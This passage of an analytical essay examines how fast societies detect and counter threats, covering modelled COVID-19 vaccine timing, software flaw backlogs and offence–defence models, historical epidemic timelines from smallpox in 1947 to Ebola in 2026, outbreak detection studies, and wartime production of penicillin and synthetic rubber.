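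If governments had kept the same restrictions as in reality, the earlier vaccine would have prevented an estimated 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 57 per cent of the total. Barnsley and colleagues also modelled larger investments, with every country able to start vaccinating on 20 April without running out of doses and health systems strong enough to vaccinate at least 40 per cent of people in the first year. In that scenario, the vaccine would have prevented an estimated 11.01 million deaths.

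They thought governments would probably lift restrictions sooner if more people had protection, and that the virus would then spread faster among everyone else. The table gives the deaths prevented in each case.

| Restrictions | Vaccine in 100 days | With more manufacturing and stronger health systems |
|---|---|---|
| As in reality | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Eased over six months, schools first | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
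| Lifted within two months of reaching a vaccination target | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

Even the fastest reopening would have saved millions of lives and given each country an average of 70 more days without restrictions. The extra investment would also have saved more lives if restrictions ended quickly, 3.4 million instead of 2.7 million.

Of the 8.33 million deaths that would have been prevented, 4.8 million would have been in lower-middle-income countries, many of which had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries would have avoided only 1.33 million more deaths, because their actual vaccination campaigns prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could.

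The 8.33 million figure does not measure the value of faster design alone, because even the basic scenario moves mass production and delivery, and everything before them, forward by 232 days. Dividing the deaths by the days gives an average of about 36,000 lives for each day gained, so shortening design by two days might have saved around 70,000 lives. This estimate is crude, since some days would have mattered much more than others, but it shows that cutting the time by 0.6 per cent can be worthwhile.

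The study models better manufacturing and health systems only in combination with a faster vaccine, so it doesn't show what those improvements would have achieved alone. Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that people might have behaved differently if they had known a vaccine was coming, and that earlier vaccination could have changed which variants evolved. A variant like Omicron might have appeared sooner and reduced the benefit. CEPI, which promotes the 100-day target, funded the work, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

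Esvelt is much less hopeful about 100 days. He points out that 100 days after scientists sequenced Omicron in South Africa, it had infected a quarter of Americans and as many as half of Europeans. In his view, testing, approval, manufacturing and especially distribution can't keep up with a virus that spreads that fast, however quickly scientists design a vaccine. He expects a virus that attackers released in several airports at once to spread considerably faster.

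The simple formula supports his claim about speed. If cases doubled every two days and there were always enough people to infect, one case would grow to more cases than Denmark has people in about 45 days.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Barnsley and colleagues modelled a virus that lockdowns and distancing had slowed, so most of the deaths were still to come on day 100. Omicron spread faster by nature, and fewer people were willing to stay at home to stop it. A 100-day vaccine could therefore save most of the lives at risk in one pandemic but arrive after the main wave of another.

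Omicron is a better example of fast infection than of fast harm, because many people already had some protection from vaccines or earlier infections. A new and deadlier virus might frighten people into staying home, which would slow its spread. But the workers who supply food, water and power can't all stay home, and Esvelt argues that they need protective equipment made before the outbreak starts.

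### When flaws arrive faster than fixes

Unlike vaccine developers, who usually deal with one new pathogen at a time, software developers deal with a steady stream of flaws, so the number they can fix each week may matter more than how long each fix takes. If people find flaws at a rate *a* and fix them at a lower rate *b*, the backlog grows at a rate of *a* − *b*, however short the time spent on each fix.

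Suppose a company learns of 100 software flaws a week and fixes 60. After a year it has a backlog of 2,080, and if it fixes flaws in the order they are reported, a new one will wait about 35 weeks. Now suppose an AI system writes each patch in a minute instead of a day. If the company's reviewers can still approve only 60 patches a week, the backlog still grows by 40 a week. If the AI system also doubles the number of flaws found, the backlog grows by 140 a week.

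The count of unfixed flaws exaggerates the danger in one way, because some flaws are more serious than others. A company that always fixes the worst ones first may have a long backlog that contains little an attacker could use. But working out which flaws are worst also takes time.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that AI is creating this kind of bottleneck. AI models have made it easy to produce reports of possible flaws, but somebody still has to check that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is, prepare and review a patch, and release it. They expect the problem to be especially bad for open-source software, whose maintainers don't automatically get more money or time when they get more reports.

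They add up the costs of these steps separately. The cost of one confirmed flaw is the cost of generating and checking all the reports, divided by the number that are genuine. If, for illustration, an AI system produces 1,000 reports at $5 each, an expert spends two hours checking each one at $100 an hour, and 100 are genuine, each confirmed flaw costs $2,050. Free computing would reduce that only to $2,000, because Amdahl's law applies to cost as it does to time. A more accurate system that found 200 genuine flaws in 1,000 reports would halve the cost per flaw.

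So computing could still help a great deal if it made reports more reliable or did some of the checking. Pesoli and colleagues describe how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, connected an AI model to its existing tools for testing, removing duplicates, checking patches and preparing releases. Mozilla reported that Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 bugs for one version of Firefox, and it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla could evidently fix flaws in large numbers. But it has experienced security staff and a direct way to send updates to its users, and many software projects have neither.

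### When both sides invest more

Lohn doubts that asking which side the offence–defence balance favours is very useful, since defenders want to improve it either way. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. Cheaper computing has an effect similar to that of more investment, because both sides can do more with the same money.

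Their software model concerns zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, both at random. On average, the attacker then has *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days.

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the number drops back to nine, and if each finds all 100, it drops to zero. More investment helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later helps the defender, because hardly any flaws remain for the attacker to find alone.

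Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army can't guard a whole border, so invaders concentrate on the gaps. With enough soldiers on both sides, the defender can fill the gaps, and the advantage of defending from cover becomes decisive.

This result is encouraging if computing power keeps growing, but it depends on strong assumptions. The model has one round and a fixed number of flaws, while real developers keep adding code and new flaws with it. Defenders therefore have to find flaws faster than developers create them. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, looked for evidence that years of searching had left programs with fewer flaws to find. He couldn't rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate over long periods. A constant rate would be hard to reconcile with defenders using up the supply. His data are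 more than 20 years old, and AI systems search much more thoroughly than the people and tools of that time.

The backlog model conflicts with another assumption, that a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose the defender can fix only 30 of the 100 flaws during the period, chosen at random from those it has found. If each side finds 50, the attacker can expect 35 usable flaws. If each side finds all 100, the attacker has 70. More searching by both sides now always helps the attacker, and never reaches a point where it starts to favour the defender. Whether easier flaw-finding helps defenders may therefore depend on how many fixes they can install.

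*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the related objection that the result matters only if companies invest in defence. A company that spends nothing gets no benefit from better defensive tools, while its attackers still improve.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the attacker gains less if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as may well happen if they use similar AI models. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a similar result from a model of the zero-day market by James Houghton of MIT, Collin Greene of Facebook and Ryan Ellis of Harvard. They found that better search tools are worth much more to defenders than to attackers, because the tools help defenders find flaws that attackers have already stockpiled.

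Garfinkel and Dafoe don't expect every contest to turn in the defender's favour. Suppose each missile interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target and the defender fires two at every missile. On average, 4 per cent of the missiles get through. If both sides multiply their spending by 100, that share stays the same, but the expected number getting through rises from 0.4 out of 10 missiles to 40 out of 1,000. To turn the contest in its favour, the defender would need enough interceptors to cover every possible path, but they would get in each other's way long before there were that many.

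They left attacks with pathogens for future work, so we can't tell from their model whether biology is more like software or missile defence. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model. Defences such as clean air don't depend on finding a cure, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Neither source gives a formula like the one for zero-days.

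### Layers of defence and the speed of detection

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) modelled what would happen if AI let attackers make enormous numbers of different attempts. If each of *n* independent defences fails with probability *p*, an attempt gets past all of them with probability *p*^*n*. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*.

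In this formula, adding defences greatly reduces the chance of a breach. In one of Lohn's examples, each defence fails 43 per cent of the time, but ten of them together keep the chance of a breach by any of five attackers down to about one in a thousand. Each extra defence lets the target withstand 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so offsetting a millionfold increase in attempts would take about 17 more. Lohn calls such increases relatively small, and they are compared with the growth in attempts, but the resulting 27 independent defences would be a lot for most organisations to run. He acknowledges that each one may cost money, slow down work and annoy users.

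Lohn also modelled defences that only delay an intruder until somebody notices. Let *λ* be the rate at which defenders detect intruders and *τ* the time an intruder takes to get past one defence. The chance of getting past all *n* defences undetected is e^(−*λτn*). Lohn calls *λτ* the "defensive speed advantage". It stays the same if attackers and defenders both become ten times faster, but attackers can then make ten times as many attempts in a month. When *λτ* is one, two or three extra defences would make up for the additional attempts.

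A change in relative speed matters far more. With 20 defences, a million attempts and a *λτ* of one, the chance of any breach is about 0.2 per cent. If attackers double their speed and defenders don't, *λτ* falls to a half and a breach becomes practically certain, with about 45 successful attempts on average. Defenders would then need 40 defences to restore the original risk.

Lohn finds it hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Some parts of an attack depend on things that AI doesn't make faster, such as a person opening a fraudulent email, the capacity of a network or the speed of a hard drive. Defenders can also slow attackers by limiting large transfers, locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions. These measures improve *λτ* without more computing power.

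In his last model, attackers learn from their failures. Any defence they beat stays broken until somebody detects them and repairs it. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and a 5 per cent chance of detection at each attempt, the risk that at least one of 100,000 attackers causes a breach is a little under 5 per cent. Doubling any one of the number of defences, the attempts needed to beat each defence or the rate of detection cuts the risk to about one in 100 million.

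Like Drexler's redundant parts, though, the defences may share a flaw. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one flaw lets an attacker past all of them, the overall risk can't fall below 1 per cent, no matter how many more the defender adds. Lohn also notes that an exposed web service may have few lines of defence. React2Shell was a flaw in that kind of service.

Lohn's results and the missile-defence model both involve layers that each stop some attacks. They seem to contradict each other mainly because the cost of a layer grows differently as attacks increase. An interceptor can stop only one missile, so a defender who faces 100 times as many missiles needs 100 times as many interceptors for the same protection. A login check can examine every attempt at very little extra cost. But if a security analyst has to investigate each alert, defence becomes more like firing interceptors, because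 enough attacks will use up the analysts' time. Cheap computing could help most in these cases, if AI systems can investigate the alerts reliably enough for people to trust them.

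## How fast past epidemics were detected and countered

Models can estimate how much harm a day of delay causes, but only real responses show how long each step took. The table gives dates for nine outbreaks. A vaccine counts as available once regulators have authorised it or a trial has shown that it works. For the three influenza outbreaks, the last three columns refer to the United States. The last two rows cover outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

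| Outbreak | Start | Detection | Vaccine available | Wide use | Peak of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, New York, 1947 | March 1947 | April 1947 | Before the outbreak | April 1947 | No real peak (12 cases) |
| Influenza, 1957 | February 1957, in China | April 1957 | August 1957 | Late 1957 | October 1957 |
| Influenza, 1976 | January 1976 | February 1976 | October 1976 | October to December 1976 | None |
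| Influenza, 2009 | By March 2009, in Mexico | April 2009 | September 2009 | November and December 2009 | October 2009 |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014–16 | December 2013 | March 2014 | July 2015 | Not during the outbreak | Autumn 2014 |
| COVID-19 | Late 2019 | December 2019 | December 2020 | 2021, later in many poor countries | January 2021, for reported deaths |
| Mpox, 2022 | By April 2022 | May 2022 | Before the outbreak | August and September 2022 | August 2022 |
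| Ebola, Kasai, 2025 | August 2025 | September 2025 | Before the outbreak | From mid-September 2025 | September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), 2026 | January or February 2026 | May 2026 | Not by 1 December 2026 | Not by 1 December 2026 | Probably August or September 2026 |

New York is the only clear case in which a vaccine was widely used in time, though Kasai may be another. In 1957, 2009 and 2022, some people were vaccinated before the peak, but most doses came during or after it. COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about a month before reported deaths first peaked globally, far too late to prevent that peak. Both large Ebola outbreaks seem to have peaked before anyone had shown that a vaccine worked.

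Nine outbreaks are too few to separate the effects of computing, money and luck, since the viruses, countries and decades all differ. They can show that one stage took months when the others were ready. The sample is also biased towards outbreaks that grew large, because those are the ones people remember. In May 2026 a private hospital in Uganda took a sample from a man with Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus, on the day he arrived, and a laboratory confirmed the infection four days later (WHO, 2026). Uganda had no vaccine for this virus but ended its outbreak by early September (Gavi, *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*, 2026). Few people outside the region will remember Uganda's outbreak, unlike the one across the border in the DRC, where the same virus infected more than 12,000 people.

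The date of the peak also depends partly on the response. If a vaccine stops an outbreak at a dozen cases, the peak comes early because the vaccine worked. Judging a countermeasure by whether it came before the peak can therefore make a quick success look late.

### Vaccines that already existed

In March 1947 a traveller from Mexico arrived in New York by bus with smallpox. He died within ten days, and doctors didn't recognise the disease until other patients fell ill. Laboratories confirmed it in early April. A smallpox vaccine had existed for about 150 years, so the city only had to find enough doses and persuade people to get vaccinated. The health commissioner reported that more than six million people received a dose within about a month. Twelve people caught smallpox and two died.

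Detection took about five weeks in New York, longer than the vaccination campaign. Health workers also isolated patients and traced their contacts, so nobody can say how much the vaccine helped.

The outbreak in Kasai, a province of the DRC, went similarly. The government declared it on 4 September 2025, about two weeks after a hospital admitted the first known patient. A global stockpile already held a licensed vaccine against that species of Ebola virus, and vaccination began about ten days after the declaration. According to allAfrica's *Democratic Republic of the Congo Declares End of 16th Ebola Outbreak* (2025), more than 47,500 people received a dose. The outbreak occurred in a rural area with poor roads and telecommunications, and ended with 64 cases and 45 deaths.

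Vaccination can be slow even when a vaccine is already in storage, as it was in the US during the 2022 mpox outbreak. US regulators had approved a vaccine in 2019, and the government owned hundreds of thousands of finished doses. But many of them stayed in Denmark until July because US inspectors hadn't yet approved the plant that filled the vials. US cases peaked in early August, and most of the roughly 1.2 million doses were given after that. By then, many of the men at highest risk had also cut back on sexual partners, which probably did a lot to bring cases down.

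The delay was far longer in Africa. A closely related form of mpox had been spreading in Nigeria since 2017. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has had more mpox than any other country, did not begin vaccinating until October 2024. Both delays were in distributing vaccines and making the decisions that allowed distribution, and neither involved a shortage of computing power.

### Making influenza vaccines in eggs

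Influenza changes so often that manufacturers must make a new vaccine for each pandemic. In April 1957 Maurice Hilleman, a US Army microbiologist, read a newspaper report about a large epidemic in Hong Kong and asked for samples. He found that hardly anyone had antibodies to the virus. Manufacturers received the virus in May and had their first doses ready by August. They grew it in fertilised hens' eggs, so Hilleman advised them to make sure farmers didn't kill their roosters at the end of the hatching season.

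The virus reached the United States by June and spread quickly when schools reopened. The wave peaked in October, while companies were still shipping doses, so the vaccine had little effect on it.

An influenza vaccine took longer to arrive in 2009 than in 1957, even though scientists had far better computers and could publish a new virus's genome within days of identifying it. US laboratories identified the 2009 virus in mid-April, and the first Americans outside trials received a dose in early October, almost six months later. The equivalent wait in 1957 was about four months. More careful testing explained some of the difference, but companies also still grew the virus in eggs, where the new strain grew poorly. Far fewer doses were ready by the October peak than officials had projected in the summer.

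Faster detection of the 2009 pandemic would have helped somewhat. The study *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* estimates that testing samples from California more urgently could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. Containment was unlikely even then, because the virus had already spread throughout Mexico and the United States, helped by Easter travel. The extra week would still have helped with the vaccine if manufacturers had used it.

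### COVID-19, stage by stage

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which was of a new type, carries genetic instructions for one viral protein. Moderna could make it from a published genetic sequence, without eggs or the virus itself. The table breaks down the vaccine's 342 days.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the sequence | 11 January 2020 (still 10 January in the Americas) | – |
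| Design fixed | 13 January | 2 |
| First volunteer has a dose | 16 March | 63 |
| Phase III trial begins | 27 July | 133 |
| First results on protection | 16 November | 112 |
| US authorisation | 18 December | 32 |

Some time had already passed before the event in the table's first row. The earliest known patients fell ill in December 2019 or earlier, and health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia on 31 December. A laboratory in Shanghai had a complete sequence by 5 January. It didn't publish the sequence for another six days, three times as long as the design work took, partly because the Chinese government had restricted such releases.

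Moderna finished its first batch of vaccine on 7 February. It then had to check that the vials were sterile and contained the right material before shipping them to the US government on 24 February. Regulators had to allow the trial before anyone could receive a dose. Nine weeks from design to first volunteer was extremely fast, and Moderna managed it partly because it had already run human trials of similar vaccines against other viruses.

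The longest interval was from March to July, when developers looked for a safe and effective dose, planned a trial with 30,000 volunteers and prepared for large-scale manufacturing. Better software might have shortened the planning, but not the wait between doses or the time immunity takes to develop.

Moderna's Phase III trial went faster because the epidemic was getting worse. The company based its first analysis on 95 infections among volunteers, which accumulated quickly as cases surged in the autumn. If Americans had controlled the virus as well as New Zealanders did, the same trial would have taken much longer. A country that slows an epidemic may therefore need to run its trials elsewhere.

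Britain began vaccinating with the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 8 December 2020. Israel had given at least one dose to about half its population by the end of February 2021. The first doses from COVAX reached Ghana on 24 February, eleven weeks after the British campaign began, but the supplies that followed were small. By the end of 2021, about 58 per cent of people worldwide had received at least one dose, but less than 10 per cent had in low-income countries. WHO had asked every country to vaccinate 40 per cent of its population by then, but 92 of its 194 member states missed the target.

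Vaccines therefore came before the peak in some countries but not in others. The United States and Britain had their deadliest weeks in January 2021, when few people had received a dose. New Zealand closed its borders and fully vaccinated about 90 per cent of people aged 12 and over by mid-December 2021, before its first large wave in early 2022. Its vaccination campaign began later than Britain's, but far fewer of its people died, because border controls kept the virus from spreading widely before most people were vaccinated.

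### An antiviral took twice as long

Design took up much more of the time for Paxlovid, Pfizer's pill for treating COVID-19. Its main ingredient blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself. Pfizer's chemists started from a compound the company had developed against SARS in the early 2000s, but they had to alter it because it worked poorly as a pill. They made the final molecule in July 2020, six months after the virus's genetic sequence appeared. The first volunteers took it in early 2021, after animal safety tests, and the main trial began that summer. US regulators authorised the drug on 22 December 2021, 711 days after the sequence appeared.

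Finding the right molecule took about a quarter of that time. By Amdahl's law, finding it instantly would have made the whole response about a third faster, saving up to six months but leaving the other 17. Computing could evidently do much more for a drug like this than for Moderna's vaccine.

In the main trial, Pfizer's Covid pill Paxlovid cut hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90 per cent among unvaccinated people at high risk. It came just as Omicron was spreading. The US was recording several hundred thousand cases a day, and the government had only about 65,000 courses to send out at first. Supply caught up during 2022, but by then more people had some immunity, and Pfizer's later trial found no clear benefit in people who were vaccinated or had no known risk factors.

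An old drug helped much sooner. In June 2020, 157 days after the genome sequence of the Covid-19 virus was published, a large British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals already stocked it, so doctors could prescribe it the same day. Testing accounted for most of the delay, because no new drug had to be designed or manufactured. This suggests that using computers to search existing drugs could help, provided that a large trial is ready to test the candidates.

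### Two Ebola epidemics that outran the trials

The first patient in the West African Ebola epidemic fell ill in December 2013, but laboratories didn't identify the virus until March 2014. Canadian scientists had published a vaccine that protected monkeys in 2005. No one had paid to test it in people, because Ebola outbreaks had been small and the likely customers were poor. The first volunteers received the vaccine in October 2014, around the time the epidemic peaked.

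A trial of an Ebola vaccine began in Guinea in March 2015. Researchers vaccinated the contacts of each new patient, and the contacts of those contacts, either at once or after three weeks. By July the trial had shown that the vaccine worked, but weekly cases had already fallen from hundreds to a handful, and more than 11,000 people had died. The vaccine's design had been ready for almost a decade, and even a small safety trial in those years would have shortened the response by months.

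The 2026 epidemic, caused by Bundibugyo virus, went undetected for even longer. The first patient initially known to the authorities fell ill on 24 April. Genetic sequencing later led WHO to date the start to February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). *Study suggests Congo's Ebola outbreak began months before detection* (Tasamba, 2026) describes a report in *Science* that dates the start to January or earlier. Researchers interviewed about 100 people around the mining town of Mongbwalu and found more than 500 suspected cases between mid-January and 15 May, when the government declared the outbreak.

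The outbreak grew from one case to about 500 in 120 days, so it doubled roughly nine times, or once every 13 days. At that rate, it would have been about a fifth of the size if detected a month earlier. This estimate is rough because the researchers worked from descriptions of symptoms and most of these patients were never tested.

Local doctors mistook early cases for malaria and typhoid. Once they suspected Ebola, the provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard kit, and all came back negative. KBC's *DRC Ebola outbreak* explains that the local tests were for the Zaire species, which caused most earlier epidemics. Scientists in the capital, Kinshasa, then found the virus with other tests. The right kit in the province might have saved several days, but WHO received no alert until 5 May, so the kit accounts for little of the delay.

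Some of the evidence was available much earlier. The *Science* researchers used photographs and WhatsApp messages as well as doctors' notes and funeral biographies. DW's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* cites a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people in the area since 30 March. Software that looked for clusters of deaths in local messages could conceivably have raised an alarm in April or before. It would have needed access to private conversations, and a health worker would still have had to travel through a conflict zone to take samples. But this is one of the better examples of where computing could have helped, because the information existed and nobody had combined it.

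Premium Times' *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* reports that Oxford scientists took the vaccine from concept to human trial in eight weeks, using the same technology as the Oxford–AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. By 13 July, the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, according to the University of Oxford (2026).

allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reports that the first participant in a trial of whether the vaccine protects people received a dose on 30 November. That was 199 days after the government declared the outbreak and 20 weeks after the university announced the 620,000 doses. In between, researchers tested the vaccine's safety in Britain and Uganda, a WHO advisory group reviewed the results, and the DRC's regulator gave permission. By the time of that first dose,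 the country had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

Even an existing vaccine was slow to arrive. Laboratory and animal tests suggested that Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire species, might also give some protection against Bundibugyo, so WHO considered using it. In May, WHO's representative in the DRC said this would take two months, but the trial that included Ervebo didn't begin until October. Reuters' *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment and prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026) reports that vaccine results are not likely until 2027.

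New cases had probably peaked before the trial of the Oxford vaccine began. The Standard's *Ebola may have been spreading in DRC weeks before it was detected* (2026) gives 4,450 confirmed cases by 11 August, and The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) gives 7,890 by 23 September and 11,504 by 16 November. New cases therefore averaged about 560 a week in the earlier period and 470 in the later one. A new vaccine did not contribute to this decline. WHO and its partners reported in a joint statement, carried in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), that they had controlled most of the early centres of the epidemic after expanding testing, treatment and safe burials. They also warned that the virus was still reaching new areas, so a later and higher peak was still possible.

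Trials in an epidemic can also be slow because they need more patients when a smaller share of them die. A parallel trial of treatments needed more than 1,000 patients because only 21 per cent of those taking part were dying, compared with about 50 per cent across the wider outbreak. Suppose a drug cuts deaths by a third. By a standard calculation, each group in the trial needs about 130 patients if half of untreated patients die, but about 460 if 21 per cent die, because the difference between the groups is smaller. Good basic care saves lives immediately, but it means the trial needs several times as many patients, and more computing power can't supply them.

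The vaccine trial may also struggle to find the people most likely to catch the virus, because it enrols the contacts of people with confirmed infections. Jean Kaseya, the head of the African Union's health agency, said in November that more than 80 per cent of new cases were in people not on contact lists.

### A fast response to a pandemic that never came

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new influenza virus that resembled a pig virus. One soldier died on 4 February, and laboratories identified the virus about a week later. Officials feared a repeat of 1918, when influenza killed tens of millions of people. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

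Companies had large amounts of vaccine by the summer. But their insurers refused to cover them against lawsuits, so vaccination couldn't start until Congress passed a law in August making the government liable. The campaign began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received a dose within eleven weeks. No previous influenza campaign had reached so many people before a pandemic wave.

There was no wave of infections. Blood tests suggested that the virus had infected about 230 soldiers, but nobody found it spreading outside the base, and it seems to have disappeared there too by the end of February. During the vaccination campaign, doctors noticed that some vaccinated people were developing Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, and the government halted the campaign on 16 December. Later studies put the extra risk at about one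 case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 cases in total. About 30 people with the condition died.

The vaccination campaign was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. The 1957 pandemic killed roughly 116,000 Americans. If vaccinating in advance could have prevented a quarter of the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved about 29,000 people. Counting only deaths, the campaign would have been worthwhile even if the chance of a pandemic were one in a thousand. This calculation leaves out people who survived with lasting disability, the campaign's financial cost, and possible damage to public trust in later campaigns.

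However, officials could have done better by storing the doses and waiting for signs that the virus was spreading. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised them for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. By October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed with no sign of spread. Waiting was risky because influenza travels fast, but in 1957 the United States had about four months between its first cases and its peak. At the pace of the 1976 campaign, that was enough time to vaccinate tens of millions of people.

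If computers make vaccine design cheap, governments will have to decide more often whether to vaccinate, since they could order a candidate vaccine for every suspicious virus. Designing and even manufacturing a vaccine does little harm if nobody has to take it. But whether to inject millions of healthy people depends on whether the virus will spread, and in 1976 the only reliable way to find out was to keep looking for more cases.

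### How quickly outbreaks come to light

Studies of many outbreaks are a better guide to detection speed than a few famous cases. A 2010 analysis in *PNAS* by Chan and colleagues covered 281 outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. Over that period, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14. The chance that an undiscovered outbreak would be found on any given day rose by about 7 per cent a year.

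*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the series by five years and found that detection was still improving gradually, but more slowly in recent years. This slowdown is a little discouraging for those who expect computing to solve the problem, because online news, search data and the tools to analyse them were becoming more abundant. One possible reason is that the easiest gains came first, when health workers who had relied on post and telephone got email.

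Openness probably affects reporting speed as well. China told WHO about SARS on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the date it later acknowledged as the start of the outbreak. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* found shorter delays in countries with better internet access and a freer press. These countries also tend to have better hospitals and laboratories, so the association doesn't prove that a free press causes faster reporting, but it is plausible because journalists can publish what officials would rather keep quiet.

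All these studies are limited because they can include only outbreaks that somebody eventually discovered, and because the start of an outbreak is hard to date. After researchers investigated the 2026 Ebola outbreak, its estimated start moved back by about three months.

Since 2021 many governments have used a simpler measure, the "7-1-7" target, which Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, proposed with colleagues. Under this target, health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one day and complete the first steps of a response within another seven. Those steps include investigating the cases, confirming the cause and beginning to treat patients, so the target covers only the early part of the response lag.

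The speed of detection and response varies widely between diseases. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* examined 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda from 2018 to 2022. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, a group of often deadly diseases, met all three parts of the target, but none of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did. Half of those ten took more than two weeks to detect, and their median early response took a month. Familiar diseases with effective vaccines evidently get less urgent attention than frightening ones.

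More recent figures run to mid-2025. In Liberia, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* found that health workers had detected 97 of 134 events (72 per cent) within seven days. In South Sudan, where war and displacement make the work harder, *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* found that 44 per cent of 18 outbreaks met the full 7-1-7 target.

These shares probably overstate performance somewhat. Liberia left out four outbreaks, mainly because laboratory work on them was severely delayed, so the slowest cases are missing. South Sudan had usable dates for only nine of the 25 outbreaks before it adopted the target, but for all nine outbreaks afterwards. Its record-keeping improved, but the missing earlier dates make it hard to tell whether responses became faster.

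Thailand provides by far the most data. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025, of which 827 had complete dates. Health workers met the detection target 85 per cent of the time, the notification target 73 per cent and the response target 83 per cent. Half of the events with complete dates met all three targets, close to the 52 per cent expected if success at each step were independent of success at the others (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83).

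By the same arithmetic, perfect notification would have raised the overall share to about 70 per cent. Automatic reporting from hospital records could plausibly achieve some of that gain, but it would depend more on reliable connections and shared databases than on large amounts of computing power. For dangerous and newly emerging diseases, however, detection was the step most often late. Thai health workers detected only 71 per cent of these events within a week, but notified the authorities in time in 90 per cent and responded in time in 99 per cent.

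## How fast governments and industry mobilised in disasters and war

Outbreaks can grow for weeks before anyone notices them. A war or an oil-well fire is obvious from the start, so it gives a better idea of how quickly governments and companies can move once they agree there is an emergency.

### Penicillin and synthetic rubber

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and a team at Oxford showed in 1940 that its active substance, penicillin, cured infected mice. Nobody had to design the drug, but making enough of it was very hard. In 1941 the Oxford team ran out while treating its first patient, a policeman, who had begun to recover but then died. In March 1942 treating a single American patient used about half the US supply.

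Two of the Oxford scientists working on penicillin went to the United States in July 1941 to seek help producing more of it. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers found that a waste product of corn processing greatly increased the yield, and they later got a better mould from a rotten cantaloupe. Companies learned to grow the mould in deep tanks instead of shallow bottles. The War Production Board coordinated about 20 companies and gave them priority for scarce materials. Their plants cost roughly $30 million, mostly private money that the companies could quickly write off against tax.

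Meanwhile, hundreds of British and American chemists tried to make penicillin without the mould, in case fermentation failed. Their work used more calculation than any other part of the penicillin effort. Dorothy Hodgkin worked out the molecule's structure in 1945 using X-rays and punched-card machines, but nobody found a practical way to synthesise the drug during the war. Faster computers would probably have revealed the structure sooner without getting penicillin to any more patients.

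The United States lost about 90 per cent of its natural rubber supply when Japan conquered South-East Asia in early 1942. German chemists had invented a suitable synthetic rubber around 1930, and American companies knew roughly how to make it. The main companies agreed to share patents in December 1941 and settled on a common recipe by March 1942. The government paid about $700 million for some 50 plants, which the companies ran.

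It also paid for two ways of making butadiene, the main ingredient. Petroleum was the cheaper source, but the petroleum plants needed the same compressors and steel vessels as plants making aviation fuel. Grain alcohol therefore supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944. Backing both methods saved a lot of time, though it looked wasteful.

| Year | US penicillin (billion units) | US general-purpose synthetic rubber (tons) |
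|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Very little | 3,700 |
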